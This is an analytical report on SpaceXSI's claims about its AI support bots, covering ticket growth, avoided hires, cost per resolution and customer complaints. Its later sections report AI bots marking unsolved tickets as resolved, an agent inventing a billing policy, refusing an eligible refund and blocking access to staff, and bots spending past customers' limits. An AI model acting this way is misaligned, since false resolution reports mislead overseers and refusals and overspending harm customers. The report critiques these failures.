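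Reading a sample helps if such mistakes are common. In ten minutes, the engineer could open 20 of the 204 tickets at random and spend 30 seconds on each. If 10 tickets in the batch don't belong there, the engineer has about a 65% chance of opening at least one of them. If only two don't belong, the chance falls to about 19%. It would be better to spend the ten minutes on tickets the bot lists because they least clearly belong in the batch or raise a second subject. The bot may miss some doubtful tickets, so the engineer could also check a few at random.

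A mistake in the rule would also affect many people at once. A bot with an approved batch can send the same wrong explanation to every customer before the first one replies, while an employee answering tickets one by one may notice the error after a few annoyed replies. SpaceXSI's documentation warns that an approval doesn't undo completed work, and nobody can take back an email that a customer has read.

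The number of customers who wrote back after the sweep would be a good measure of how well it worked. If 3 of the 204 still had a problem, the company saved hours of repetitive work with little harm. If 40 did, much of that work came back to the staff a day later. Bowie and Hopkinson's figure measures only how quickly tickets were closed, so it doesn't show how many were closed wrongly.

### Who does what

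The table lists the main tasks and how SpaceXSI divided them between bots and people.

| Task | Done by bots | Approved by people | Kept by people | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating a ticket | Reading it and proposing the next step | Proposed write actions, at the start of the rollout | Correcting the bot after a bad run | How often the proposal is right |
| Replying to a customer | Support Bot handles customer-facing communication | Every reply, at the start | | Which replies still need approval |
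| Issuing a refund | Proposing it, as in the invented ticket | Any refund, under the original rule | | Whether a bot may now issue one alone |
| Noticing a product failure | IncidentWatch finds the spike and alerts the team | | Responding to the alert | How many failures it misses |
| Closing tickets after a failure | IncidentSweep selects and closes them | The batch as a whole | | How many tickets the engineer opens, and how many customers write back |
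| Billing support in accounting | Billing Support Bot works under the Billing Lead | Cases where the bot asks for approval | Cases where the bot asks for judgment | How it divides the work with Support Bot |
| Improving the support operation | Helping staff understand how it is working | | | Who checks the findings |
| Signing in with a passkey or single sign-on | Asking a person to take over | | Completing the sign-in | How often this interrupts support work |

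## Do the ticket and headcount figures hold up?

SpaceXSI's support team probably did receive far more tickets after the merger, and it probably handled them without recruiting anyone. Both claims are less impressive than they sound. The starting point for the 175% increase in tickets is unclear, and few companies could have hired many people in the 39 days between the merger and the date on the post. The figure of 200 avoided hires is the weakest, because it could describe a support team that began with 114 people or one that began with 16, depending on what managers assumed would happen without Grok Bot.

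### Tickets up 175%

SpaceXSI says its "new combined team" saw a 175% increase in tickets, which means 2.75 times as many. For example, a team that used to get 4,000 a week would now get 11,000. A new team has no earlier tickets of its own, so someone had to choose an older number for comparison.

Suppose Cursor's team got 4,000 tickets a week before the merger, the former xAI's team got 2,000, and the combined team now gets 11,000. That is a rise of 175% from Cursor's old total, or 83% from the two teams' old totals combined. The first comparison would count xAI's existing tickets as growth, even though the people who answered them also joined the combined team. The second is fairer and is the more natural reading of the company's sentence.

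Cursor's own total may also be hard to determine. Graphite (2026), a code review company that had become part of Cursor, advertised for a support engineer in April. An old count of Cursor's tickets might or might not include Graphite's.

The dates being compared matter just as much. Cursor's annualized revenue roughly doubled between February and June, to about $4 billion, according to Amplifying's *Cursor*, a profile on a site that tracks AI coding tools. If tickets grew in step with revenue, they would have at least doubled between February and September even without any from Grok Bot customers. A comparison starting on 14 August would leave out that earlier growth, but tickets would then have had to double about every 27 days to reach 2.75 times their starting level by 22 September.

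That is possible, because the merger came in an unusually busy week. Within four days, SpaceXSI released the Grok Bot beta and a new language model, Grok 4.6, and Cursor announced in *Cursor is now a part of SpaceX* (2026) that its sale was complete. New Grok Bot users would have asked which plans included it and why a bot couldn't sign in to their email. Cursor's existing customers would have asked how the new owner would affect their code and bills, and some were worried about losing OpenAI's models.

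Many of these questions come up only once. If the 175% figure comes from the busiest weeks of a launch, it overstates the long-term need for staff, since companies rarely hire permanent employees for a short peak. But Osmonbekov reported that the number of paying Grok Bot users doubled between September and early October, so demand may have kept growing after the date on the post.

Product failures can also inflate the ticket count. Bowie and Hopkinson wrote that by the time a failure ends, "hundreds or thousands of customers may be waiting for a response". If one failure added 2,000 tickets to a normal week of 4,000, the total would rise by half, although the engineers would have only one problem to fix. Staff could answer most of those extra tickets with a macro, without AI. Suppose 3,000 of the 11,000 weekly tickets in the earlier example were of this kind, and almost none of the original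 4,000 were. The other 8,000 would be twice the old number, so the team would need about 100% more people to answer them individually, rather than the 175% the headline figure suggests.

A merger can also change what a company counts. If one of the old teams answered some customers through a shared inbox or a forum, moving those conversations into the ticketing system would add tickets without adding customers. SpaceXSI may have corrected for all of this. The increase is easy to believe given the launches, but 175% could mean that customers had nearly three times as many problems, or that a smaller increase coincided with a few bad outages and a new way of counting.

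### How could the same team handle them?

A simple formula connects tickets and staff:

L = T(1 − a)/p

L is the number of support workers, T is the number of tickets that arrive each week, a is the resolution rate, and p is the number of tickets one worker handles in a week. If 1,000 tickets arrive, AI closes 60% of them and each worker handles 20, the other 400 tickets require 20 workers. With 2,750 tickets and the same rates, 1,100 would be left for people, and the company would need 55 workers. The company can stay at 20 workers only if AI closes a larger share, each worker handles more tickets, or both.

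The 80% that Nolan reported for Cursor in December 2025 means that AI closed 80 of every 100 tickets and people handled 20, leaving aside for now whose tickets they were. If 275 tickets arrive instead and people work no faster, they can still handle only 20, so AI must close the other 255, or 92.7%. The share that reaches people would fall from 20% to 7.3%. AI would therefore have to close many of the kinds of tickets it used to pass on, which are usually the harder ones.

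If AI instead kept closing 80% of tickets, people would receive 55 of the 275, and each worker would have to handle 2.75 times as many as before. If AI improved a little, to 85%, people would receive about 41, and each worker would have to handle about twice as many as before.

The 80% may describe tickets from Cursor's employees, and if so, we don't know the starting share for customers. If AI closed half of customers' tickets before the merger, it would now have to close about 82% for the same number of staff to keep up at the same pace. If it closed none, it would now have to close about 64%, which many software companies could plausibly reach with current AI. The company's claim is therefore easier to believe if the two teams had little automation in August.

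Each worker may also have been able to handle more. Fisher and Hudson claimed a gain of 5 to 10 times, much more than 2.75, but Cursor's engineers already had that gain when the merger began and would have needed a further one. The former xAI's team may have had more room to improve. By June, two months before Grok Bot's public release, SpaceXSI was advertising that its AI support tools allowed "3x more tickets handled per agent". If that figure was accurate and xAI's own support staff hadn't yet adopted the tools, adopting them could have let the staff handle their part of the increase without Grok Bot.

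Some of the gain may have had nothing to do with AI. If the staff had been busy for 70% of their shifts, working the remaining time would have let them handle about 1.4 times as many tickets. Merging the teams also helps a little, because people who support one product can answer questions about the other when their own is quiet.

The public evidence doesn't show whether AI is resolving more tickets alone or workers are handling them faster. Support Bot writes to customers, which suggests that AI closes more tickets alone, but people may still approve many of its replies. IncidentSweep shows how the distinction can blur. An engineer who handles the usual 100 tickets in a week and also approves a batch of 204 has handled 304. Strictly, AI closed none of the 204 alone, but approving them took only ten minutes, so the effect on staffing is about the same as if it had. SpaceXSI could describe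 the batch as either very high productivity for the engineer or a very high rate of automation.

A team can also avoid hiring by letting customers wait. The formula works only if the company closes tickets as fast as they arrive. If 2,750 arrive each week and the team and its bots close 2,000, the backlog grows by 750 a week. Something like this happened at n8n, a maker of automation software, before it built its own AI agent. Plain's *How n8n built AI-first support that handles 60% of tickets automatically* describes a team of eight facing more than 2,000 tickets a week, with customers waiting two or three weeks for a reply. The size of SpaceXSI's backlog before and after the merger is unknown.

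n8n's later experience is more encouraging for SpaceXSI. Its tickets eventually rose 20-fold while its support team only doubled, according to a later case study by Plain, whose software both companies use. Handling 2.75 times as many tickets with the same staff would be a smaller achievement than that.

### Did the company hire nobody?

SpaceXSI words this claim in two ways. In the summary under the post's title, it mentions expansion "without adding headcount", while in the text it says it has "not had to hire any new people". The two can differ, because a company that replaces five support workers who resign has hired five people without adding headcount.

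The larger problem is how little time had passed. To recruit 200 people between 14 August and 22 September, SpaceXSI would have had to hire more than seven every working day. It would have needed to advertise the jobs, interview candidates, wait for them to leave their old employers and train them on a changing range of products. Even if it had started recruiting on the day of the merger, it would have had at best a few new people answering tickets by late September. So even without AI, SpaceXSI would have had to rely on its existing staff for most of those weeks, perhaps with help from an outside contractor.

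The post's current wording was online by 10 November, so if the company updated the figures when it changed the name in the post, they might cover as many as 88 days. Some new employees could have started work in that time, which would make the absence of hires more meaningful, although training 200 would still have been very difficult.

On the other hand, recruitment could have begun before 14 August. SpaceX had agreed in June to buy Cursor, and Cursor had been building up its support team since the spring. *Technical Support Engineering Manager*, a Cursor job advertisement that was online in March, was for the first managers of its support engineers. In mid-April the company advertised for engineers to cover Europe, the Middle East and Africa and for others in the Asia-Pacific region, and by May it was also looking in the Americas. Someone who accepted one of these jobs in July might have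 started in late August. SpaceXSI could reasonably leave such a person out of its "new people", since Cursor had decided to hire them before the merger, but they would still have added to the team's capacity.

Job advertisements from after the merger mostly fit the company's claim. In early September, *Careers at xAI*, a page on the job board of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), listed 290 openings at SpaceXSI under its old name. The 25 newest had all appeared within the previous 11 days, and none was in customer support. Most were for engineers and technicians at the company's data centers near Memphis, and others included fraud analyst and AI tutor. If the company had urgently needed 200 support workers, at least one of these advertisements would probably have been for them. However, the other 265 openings could have included support jobs, and Cursor kept its own careers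 page.

That page is weak evidence about support jobs. On 4 December, a few days after Cursor became Grok Build, it listed "No open positions at this time". This covered every department, including the programmers Cursor had always competed hard to recruit, so the company had almost certainly moved its advertisements to SpaceXSI's site.

SpaceXSI did want human support workers elsewhere. At the end of October, its advertisement for the job of *Support Agent, X Money* in Bastrop, Texas, was still online. The agents would be the "first point of contact" for customers of X's payment service, answering phone calls, chats and emails about problems such as blocked cards, disputed payments and fraud claims. The advertisement was more than six months old, and the company may already have filled the jobs. But it used the name SpaceXSI, so the company had updated at least the standard introduction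 that October.

These jobs belonged to the payments team, apparently a different group from the one that supports Grok and Cursor. They don't contradict the September post, but they mean it can't be taken as evidence that SpaceXSI as a whole had stopped recruiting people to help customers. Payments may be harder to automate, because a mistake costs the customer money and regulators expect the company to investigate disputes properly.

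SpaceXSI could also have added capacity that job advertisements wouldn't show, by paying an outsourcing firm to answer tickets, bringing in contractors or moving employees from other departments. Some support staff may also have left after the merger, as often happens. If so, the remaining staff had to cover their work as well as the additional tickets, and the result would be more impressive than the post suggests.

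The support headcount may also leave out engineers who build tools for the support staff. Cursor advertised for a *Software Engineer, User Operations* to build AI systems and internal tools for its support team, and the job was marked as filled by May. An engineer in this job might add as much capacity as several people answering tickets. Somebody also had to connect Grok Bot to the company's systems, read its traces and correct its mistakes during the rollout. If engineers from the Grok Bot team did much of that work, SpaceXSI had help that another company would have to pay for or find among its own staff.

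Even with these exceptions, the claim is probably true in the narrow sense that the combined support team hired nobody from outside because of the additional tickets. The company was recruiting openly for its data centers, so it would be surprising if it had hidden a large recruitment drive for support.

### Where could the 200 come from?

If AI had kept closing the same share of tickets and each worker had kept the same pace, a 175% increase in tickets would have required 175% more staff. For that increase to equal 200 people, the combined team must have started with about 114 (200 ÷ 1.75) and would have grown to about 314.

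A starting team of 114 looks large for the Cursor side alone. Amplifying puts Cursor's workforce at about 700 in June, and other accounts give more than 1,000 by the summer, so 114 people would have been between 11% and 16% of the company. For comparison, n8n, which Plain lists at 200 to 500 employees, had eight support workers when its tickets passed 2,000 a week. Cursor was also still looking for its first support engineering managers in March. A group of 100 engineers would normally have had several managers already, so the team was probably much smaller then.

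The former xAI contributed the rest of the combined team. It was a bigger company, with 1,000 to 5,000 employees according to a16z, although many built data centers or trained models. In January it was advertising for a *Grok Field Engineer* to help Grok users with technical problems, analyze trends in their requests and develop tools to automate the work. The advertised pay of $180,000 to $440,000 suggests a small group of specialists. The advertisement came down in mid-February, months before Grok Bot existed.

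The team could therefore have had 114 members, but a smaller number seems more likely. The figure of 200 additional hires could still be right for a smaller team, because managers may have had a different comparison in mind. The table gives the starting size that would lead to 200 additional hires under each of four assumptions.

| What managers assumed would happen without Grok Bot | Starting team that would need 200 more people |
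|---|---|
| Tickets rise 2.75-fold, and AI closes the same share as before | 114 |
| Tickets rise fivefold as Grok Bot grows, and AI closes the same share as before | 50 |
| Tickets rise 2.75-fold, and AI goes from closing 50% to closing none | 44 |
| Tickets rise 2.75-fold, and AI goes from closing 80% to closing none | 16 |

In the last case, people would go from handling 20 of every 100 tickets to handling all 275, so the company would need 13.75 times its original staff. A team of 16 would have to grow to about 216. Managers could have reached such a number by dividing all current tickets by the number one person can answer without AI. It would be a fair estimate of how much work AI does for the company, but a poor one of how much Grok Bot added to Cursor's earlier tools.

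The fivefold increase is easier to defend, because SpaceXSI wrote that it expected Grok Bot to "grow quickly" and to bring "another wave of users and support demand". Managers planning for a year of growth would have budgeted for more tickets than they had received by September. The 200 would then be a reasonable forecast, but it would be largely unrelated to the 175% in the sentence before it.

New products could also have raised the number of people needed per ticket. Billing questions tend to be similar across products, but a complaint that a bot sent a client the wrong file may require someone to review the bot's whole history of actions. If tickets about Grok Bot took twice as long as older ones, each worker would have handled fewer, and the company would have needed more people than the rise in tickets alone would require. The older AI agents would also have had no past tickets about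 Grok Bot to learn from, so they might have closed a smaller share of tickets at first.

Even the figure of 114 support workers is plausible for a product of Cursor's size, particularly if it included contractors or the team covered every time zone. Cursor wrote in June that its new support director would be responsible for the experience of "millions of users". Suppose there were 3 million and 1% of them wrote in each week, producing 30,000 tickets. If AI closed 80% of those and each worker handled 50 a week, Cursor would have needed 120 people. These rates are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. If only 0.3% wrote in, the same calculation would give 36.

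A large hiring plan is also believable because Cursor was still recruiting in the spring, after it had claimed large gains from AI. It might well have kept hiring when it took on another company's products and launched a new one in the same week.

However, the company could not have carried out such a plan by 22 September, so the 200 are people it might have hired later. It would have hired them in groups over many months while watching the number of tickets. If the launch questions had died down by November, or if the staff had caught up using Cursor's older tools, it could have stopped hiring after the first 50.

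## What does it cost to resolve a ticket?

SpaceXSI's figure of $0.20 to $0.30 is a believable cost for the AI's work on an easy ticket. But the cost of a whole support operation usually depends far more on how many tickets still reach a person. The figure may understate what SpaceXSI itself spends, because Elon Musk said on 1 November that Grok Bot had cost too much to run for the revenue it brought in.

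### What the figure covers

SpaceXSI wrote that "with minor optimizations" it had resolved tickets "for as low as $0.20 to $0.30", while traditional AI support tools charge a flat $1 to $4 per resolution. This compares SpaceXSI's cheapest tickets with other companies' standard prices.

With a flat price, an easy ticket costs the same as a hard one, but a Grok Bot's cost depends on how much it reads and does. Suppose a bot resolves 100 tickets. Sixty are simple questions that cost $0.25 each, thirty require checking the customer's account and cost $1 each, and ten are long investigations that cost $5 each. The total is $95, or $0.95 a ticket. The company could truthfully say that it resolves tickets for as little as $0.25, although its average is almost four times that.

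Some tickets from incidents could also be very cheap to resolve. When IncidentSweep closed 204 tickets about the same failure, the bot had to work out the answer only once.

The figure may or may not include the cost of tickets the bot fails to resolve. If a bot resolves 80 tickets at $0.25 each and tries several things on another 20 before giving up, at $1 each, the total cost is $40. That works out to $0.50 per resolved ticket, twice the cost of a successful attempt.

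### How other companies charge

The lower end of the $1 to $4 range looks roughly right. In 2025, Intercom charged $0.99 for each ticket that its Fin agent resolved. Zendesk charged $1.50 for each automated resolution bought in advance and $2 otherwise. Prices may well have changed since, because the cost of running AI models has been falling quickly.

When a supplier charges per resolution, it bears the cost of its AI's failures. If Fin worked on 100 tickets and resolved 60, the customer paid for 60. This gives the supplier a reason to improve its AI, but also to count doubtful cases as resolved.

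When Salesforce launched Agentforce in 2024, it instead charged $2 per conversation, whether or not the AI solved the problem. An AI agent that resolved half its conversations therefore cost $4 per resolution, which may be how SpaceXSI arrived at the top of its range. In 2025 Salesforce added pricing of $0.10 per action, such as looking up an order. Under this pricing, a customer pays more when the AI takes unnecessary steps, and still pays if it fails.

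Grok Bot's pricing is closest to the price per action, because usage depends on how much work a bot does, but each subscription includes a weekly allowance. According to Cursor's help page *Plans and billing*, a customer who uses up the allowance can buy more. The company doesn't refund extra usage that a bot has already consumed, so customers pay for it even if they dislike the result.

SpaceXSI wrote that Grok Bot customers pay only for what they use and that their plan already covers it. But customers pay a fixed subscription even in a week with no tickets, and they pay by usage only when they exceed the allowance it includes. If a support team uses up its allowance and hasn't arranged to buy more, its bots stop until the allowance resets. This is most likely to happen during a major failure, when the team needs them most. A team that pays for extra usage can set a monthly limit, but on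 the older Cursor plans a bot can exceed that limit to finish a task it has already started.

The allowance has also become less generous in one respect. At the August launch, SpaceXAI promised that a Bot's work "won't count against your existing usage", but on the newer subscriptions Grok Bot shares one weekly allowance with Cursor and the Grok apps. If a support bot runs under a programmer's account, a busy week for tickets could leave the programmer with less of that allowance for writing code.

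### People cost more than the AI

A company has to answer the tickets that AI can't resolve as well as those it can. The average cost of an incoming ticket is

r·c + (1 − r)·h

where r is the resolution rate, c is what the AI costs per resolution, and h is the cost of a ticket that a person handles. Suppose a person's ticket costs $10 and AI resolves 80%. With a Grok Bot at $0.25 per resolution, 100 tickets cost $20 for the AI and $200 for people, or $2.20 each. With a tool that charges $1, they cost $80 and $200, or $2.80 each. The AI costs four times as much, but the total rises by only 27%.

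The table gives the average cost per incoming ticket at several resolution rates and AI prices, with h at $10 throughout.

| Resolution rate | AI at $0.25 | AI at $1 | AI at $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $4.15 | $4.60 | $6.40 |
| 80% | $2.20 | $2.80 | $5.20 |
| 93% | $0.93 | $1.63 | $4.42 |

A company that pays $1 per resolution and resolves 80% of its tickets with AI would save $0.60 a ticket by switching to the $0.25 tool. It would save the same amount by keeping its existing tool and raising the resolution rate to about 87%. A buyer choosing between tools at $0.25 and $1 should therefore worry more about how many tickets each one resolves than about the price.

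This stops being true near the top of SpaceXSI's price range. A tool that charges $4 costs at least $4 a ticket even if it resolves every ticket, so it can't match the $2.20 above. The price of the AI also matters more where human support is cheap. If a ticket handled by a person costs $3, perhaps because the company uses an outsourcing firm, the average cost per ticket when the AI resolves 80% of them is $0.80 with the cheaper AI and $1.40 with the $1 tool.

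For a software company like SpaceXSI, $10 is probably too low. If a support engineer costs $2,000 a week, including benefits and equipment, and handles 50 tickets, each ticket costs $40. The averages at 80% then become $8.20 and $8.80. Cheaper AI still saves $0.60, but that is now only 7% of the total.

The number of hires avoided matters much more than the price of the AI. At 11,000 tickets a week, the example used earlier, AI that resolved every ticket would cost about $143,000 a year at $0.25 per ticket, or $572,000 at $1. The difference would pay for about four support engineers at $2,000 a week, whereas SpaceXSI says it avoided hiring 200 people.

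The formula can overstate the savings from a higher resolution rate, because h tends to rise as AI takes over more of the easy tickets. If raising the rate from 80% to 93% left people with cases that cost $20 each, the average would be $1.63 rather than $0.93, still well below the $2.20 average at 80%.

Using smaller models more often could lower Grok Bot's AI costs but raise the total cost if it then resolved fewer tickets. With h at $10, cutting the AI's cost from $0.25 to $0.15 would save about $0.08 per incoming ticket. If the change also lowered the resolution rate from 80% to 78%, people would have to handle two more tickets in every hundred, which would add $0.20 per incoming ticket.

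### Setup, review and mistakes

The formula leaves out the work of setting up and maintaining the bots. Suppose that takes one engineer, who costs $200,000 a year. At 11,000 tickets a week, that adds $0.35 to each ticket, which is more than SpaceXSI's figure for the AI. A small company with 500 tickets a week would pay $7.69 a ticket for the same engineer. It would probably need only part of an engineer's time, but even a tenth would add $0.77 a ticket.

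The evaluations also cost money. If a second model scores every run, the company pays for that model, and someone has to look at the bad scores.

Human review can cost more than everything the AI does. A support engineer costs $50 an hour at $2,000 for a 40-hour week, so a two-minute refund check costs $1.67. If SpaceXSI still required approval for every reply, its cheapest tickets would cost nearly $2 each, including review time. Approving a batch is much cheaper. Bowie and Hopkinson reported that the September sweep took about ten minutes, which costs $8.33 at the same rate, or $0.04 a ticket.

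Mistakes are harder to price because they vary. An unnecessary $20 refund costs $20, but a wrong answer may cost nothing or may lose a customer who pays thousands of dollars a year. If 1% of the tickets the AI closes contain a mistake that costs $50 on average, mistakes add an average of $0.50 per resolution, about twice the cost of the AI. People make mistakes too, so the comparison should include only the difference between their error rate and the bot's.

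With these additions, $0.25 per resolution could easily become $1 or $2. Other companies' tools have extra costs too, though some suppliers include part of the setup in their price. A fair comparison therefore uses the total cost of each tool, including the people who keep it working.

### What customers pay and what SpaceXSI spends

Grok Bot's price is a poor guide to what it costs to run. The cheapest plan was $120 a month in August, according to Constellation Research. Ten days after the launch, SpaceXAI added Grok Bot to some existing subscriptions, including every Cursor Teams plan (*Grok Bot is now included with more plans*, 2026). By early November, access started at $30 a month, with larger plans at $100 and $200, according to TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026). The entry price had fallen by three quarters in less than three months, although the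 plans may not have allowed the same amount of work.

Existing enterprise customers got two weeks of free use for their whole organization, starting on 3 September, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026). They paid no AI fees for any tickets their bots resolved in that time, but SpaceXSI still had to run the computers.

In *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a Cursor Pro subscriber described using 35% of the week's allowance. The account page showed this as $69.94 of Grok Bot usage, marked as included in the plan. The subscriber estimated from this that the full allowance was worth about $200 a week. The dollar estimate is uncertain because a reply in the thread said that the percentage was the accurate measure. Allowances have also changed since the launch.

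Still, $200 a week is about $870 a month, more than four times the price of the largest plan that TechSpot listed. At $0.25 a ticket, $200 would cover 800 tickets a week.

SpaceXSI may have calculated its own figure by dividing the dollars shown on a meter like this by the number of tickets resolved. If so, the $0.20 to $0.30 is the value the company puts on the usage, which could be higher or lower than what it spends. The dollar amounts may include a profit margin, and they may leave out part of the cost of the cloud computers or of training the models.

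SpaceXSI's spending is also hard to define. It owns data centers, so the direct cost of one more ticket may be little more than the electricity, plus a fee when the software uses another company's model. But it could have rented the same chips to somebody else. Musk told analysts in October that SpaceX was "hounded relentlessly" by companies looking for computing capacity and that customers were renewing contracts at higher prices, Osmonbekov reported. He wanted to divide the capacity equally between SpaceX's own AI products and its tenants, but thought Grok Bot might use most of it. If a ticket uses $0.05 of electricity and computing time that a tenant would have paid $0.40 for, $0.40 is the better estimate of what SpaceXSI gives up.

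### "Unsustainably high"

In late October, Grok Bot users began reaching their weekly limits much sooner. One user who normally didn't run out did so four days early and asked Musk on X for a reset. Musk replied on 1 November: "The cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue." TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* (2026) described the lower limits as a deliberate decision by Musk.

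TechSpot collected some of the complaints. One user's usage rose from 56% of the allowance to 100% in an hour, and another user thought the company had halved the limit. A third calculated that Grok Bot had in effect tripled in price. Some were angry mainly because nobody had warned them. When one person complained on X, Musk asked whether a larger plan would be too expensive. These are individual reports rather than measurements. It is also unclear whether the cuts affected every plan or only the cheapest.

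Less than two weeks earlier, Musk had told analysts that customers were using Grok Bot more each week. That can be a problem for a product with a fixed monthly price, because agents use more computing power than chatbots, and a customer who doubles their use can double the cost of serving them without paying more. Meta has had similar trouble with its Muse agent, which reached 10 million users within weeks of its September launch. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the agent was expensive to run and that the company expected to make its use of computing power ten times as efficient within a year, according to Osmonbekov.

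Musk's statement makes the $0.20 to $0.30 figure a less reliable measure of real cost. SpaceXSI dated its support post to September, when customers had more generous allowances that Musk later called unsustainable. If the figure reflects what a customer paid then, SpaceXSI may have been covering part of the cost. It could afford to do this for a while, because the division made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter. But a company that based its support budget on September's allowances would have faced higher costs than it had planned for in November.

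Musk's statement doesn't refute the $0.25 figure, though, because he was comparing the cost of all Grok Bot usage with all of its revenue. He gave no amounts and wasn't discussing support tickets. A ticket could cost $0.25 even if the product lost money. Suppose a customer on the $30 plan had an allowance like the one in the forum thread and used it to resolve 800 tickets a week. At $0.25 each, SpaceXSI would spend about $870 a month to serve someone who paid $30. Free trials would widen the gap by adding costs without revenue. Many users also gave their bots much longer jobs than answering a billing question.

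SpaceXSI has since reported some progress on costs, writing in its announcement of Grok Bot 1.0 that it had made the Bots "more efficient, reducing the resources required to complete tasks", but it did not say by how much. The announcement is dated 2 November, the day after Musk's reply, but *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 钛媒体, reported on 12 November that the new version had been released early that morning, Beijing time. On either date, it reached customers after the cuts. Musk had written that the cost "was" too high, so he may have thought the lower limits had already dealt with the problem.

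If the user who calculated a threefold increase was right, and it also applied to support work, the cost per ticket would rise from $0.20–$0.30 to $0.60–$0.90. That would still be less than the $0.99 Intercom charged in 2025, but Intercom didn't charge for failed attempts. At $0.90 per attempt, a bot that resolved 80% of its tickets would cost about $1.13 per resolution.

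## How good is the service for customers?

In August and September 2026, some Cursor customers struggled to get billing mistakes corrected, and several couldn't easily reach a person. Nobody outside the company can say how common this was, because the public evidence is mainly forum posts. The same complaints appeared there before Grok Bot existed. SpaceXSI highlights figures on tickets, hires and dollars, which don't measure whether customers got the help they needed.

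### How to measure it

Support managers commonly use several measures, and each has a weakness that matters more when AI does the answering.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Customer satisfaction | How customers rate the help they received | Most people ignore the survey |
| First-response time | How long customers wait for any reply | A bot can send a useless reply within seconds |
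| Time to solution | How long the problem lasts | The clock stops when the ticket closes, even if the problem continues |
| Reopening rate | The share of closed tickets on which customers write back | It misses people who give up or open a new ticket |
| Wrong answers | The share of replies that are false or break company policy | Someone has to check a random sample, which takes time |
| Reaching a person | How many messages it takes to get past the AI | An average may include only those who succeeded |

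SpaceXSI has published a figure for only one of these six measures. On its sales page, it claims a 60% cut in first-response time, but it names no customer, and the claim predates Grok Bot. First-response time is the easiest of the six to improve with AI, because an instant automatic reply is enough.

For Starlink's telephone support, *How Starlink handles 20,000 calls a day on Grok Voice* (2026), a customer story on the company's website, reports 60% "voice containment", which usually means the share of calls that end without a transfer to a person. At that rate, about 9,000 of the 15,000 callers on a weekday never speak to a person. The 60% includes both callers whose internet is working again and callers who hung up in frustration.

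### False resolution

A company records a false resolution when it counts a ticket as solved while the customer still has the problem. Bhamwani (2026), a customer of the software company Atlassian, posted an example on its community forum in April. He was waiting for a discount coupon when Atlassian began charging his card. Each time he opened a ticket, he wrote, an AI bot gave an irrelevant answer and marked the ticket as resolved. About three weeks later, an Atlassian employee apologized for the delay and noted that Bhamwani had since received a refund. Atlassian might therefore have counted several of his tickets as successes for the bot while he was still asking for help.

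Suppose AI closes 800 of 1,000 tickets, but 80 of those 800 customers still have their problem. Thirty of them write back and 50 give up. AI has solved only 720 tickets, or 72%, and one in ten of the tickets it closed remains unsolved. The company would still report a resolution rate of 80% and a reopening rate of 3.75%, both of which look good.

A low reopening rate can even be a bad sign if customers have learned that writing back is pointless. The company would catch more failures, though still not the 50 who gave up, by counting everyone who contacts it again about the same problem within, say, two weeks. That count would include replies to the old ticket, new tickets and forum posts.

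The company has to ask customers to find out which resolutions were false. A survey sent a few days after closure could ask only whether the problem is solved. The delay matters because a customer who has just been told that a refund is on its way can't yet know whether it will arrive. But the results will be biased if unhappy customers are more likely to answer. If 40% of the 80 unhappy customers answer and only 20% of the other 720 do, the company gets 32 complaints and 144 positive replies. It would conclude that 18% of its resolutions were false when the true figure was 10%. Telephoning a random sample of customers who didn't answer would help to correct this.

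Some customers get their money back without the company's help. Novak (2026) published complaints about Grok that he had obtained from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*. One customer reported that a bank had investigated and refunded the entire amount. A support team that closed such a ticket after a week without hearing from the customer would miss the problem unless it also checked disputed card payments.

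### What customers reported after the merger

The most detailed complaint is in *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, a thread on Cursor's forum from late August and early September. A customer with $275 in credits gave Grok Bot some long tasks over a weekend. The customer's plan included a separate weekly allowance for Grok Bot, but the credits shrank too. A staff member replied that this was "expected behavior", because a bot uses credits once the allowance runs out. The customer answered that about $100 in credits had disappeared while a quarter of the allowance remained.

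The customer had also emailed support and received an AI-generated reply. Another user joked that "you have to convince the bot it needs human review". The staff member then admitted being wrong about the timing, suggested that other Cursor features might have used the credits, and promised that a person would review the account. The customer said they hadn't used Cursor during that time. They later posted that they had received no response, never recovered the $275 and cancelled their subscription.

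The AI reply failed here, and so did a member of staff, who misdiagnosed the problem in public using the same phrase that the AI agent Sam had used in 2025 to explain its invented policy. In *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*, staff first said that a $0 spending limit would keep a bot within its allowance. They later corrected this, because the limit stopped new charges but not the spending of credits. Cursor's support service had told the same customer that it couldn't confirm how credits worked with Grok Bot, which was at least better than inventing an answer. But when a company's own staff are unsure of its billing rules, an AI that looks up those rules will often be unsure or wrong too.

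Other customers couldn't get past the AI. In *Web agents consume both Cursor models and other models spending*, one wrote in September that the "robot customer service acknowledged the problem" but could not contact human staff. In the same thread, a customer summarized a reply from Sam, by then labeled as AI support, and asked for a person to review the bill. In *How do I contact human support for Cursor?*, a customer whose annual subscription had renewed automatically said the AI had refused a refund they were eligible for. An employee replied that Cursor couldn't grant refunds outside its policy, which didn't settle whether this customer qualified.

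Support Bot may have replaced Sam, may write under Sam's name, or may have worked alongside Sam in September. If Sam, the older agent, was still answering most billing emails, we can learn little about Grok Bot's work from these complaints.

Customers didn't always get a quick solution even when a person was involved. One trial user's allowance ran out in the middle of a task, and they wanted only to recover the files the bot had already made. Support said on 19 August that it had passed the case to a teammate, and the user was still waiting when they posted *Grok Bot cloud workspace inaccessible after trial exhaustion*.

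Some customers have better experiences. *Grok Bot Ultra users* describes a customer on the $200 plan who had used nearly all of a week's allowance in three days. Support checked the account and reported that the customer had used 65% by the end of the first day, 84% by the second and 99% by the third. The customer was still frustrated with the limit, but had received a specific answer based on the account's data.

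Press coverage of the November usage cuts was mostly about allowances and prices, with little about support. International Business Times UK's *Grok Bot Users Say Limits Hit 100% Overnight* (2026) reported that some allowances had run out or fluctuated overnight. Musk blamed costs but didn't clarify whether users were seeing lower limits, an accounting change or a display error. A support worker, human or AI, would have needed to know which it was to answer customers correctly.

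### How much can complaints prove?

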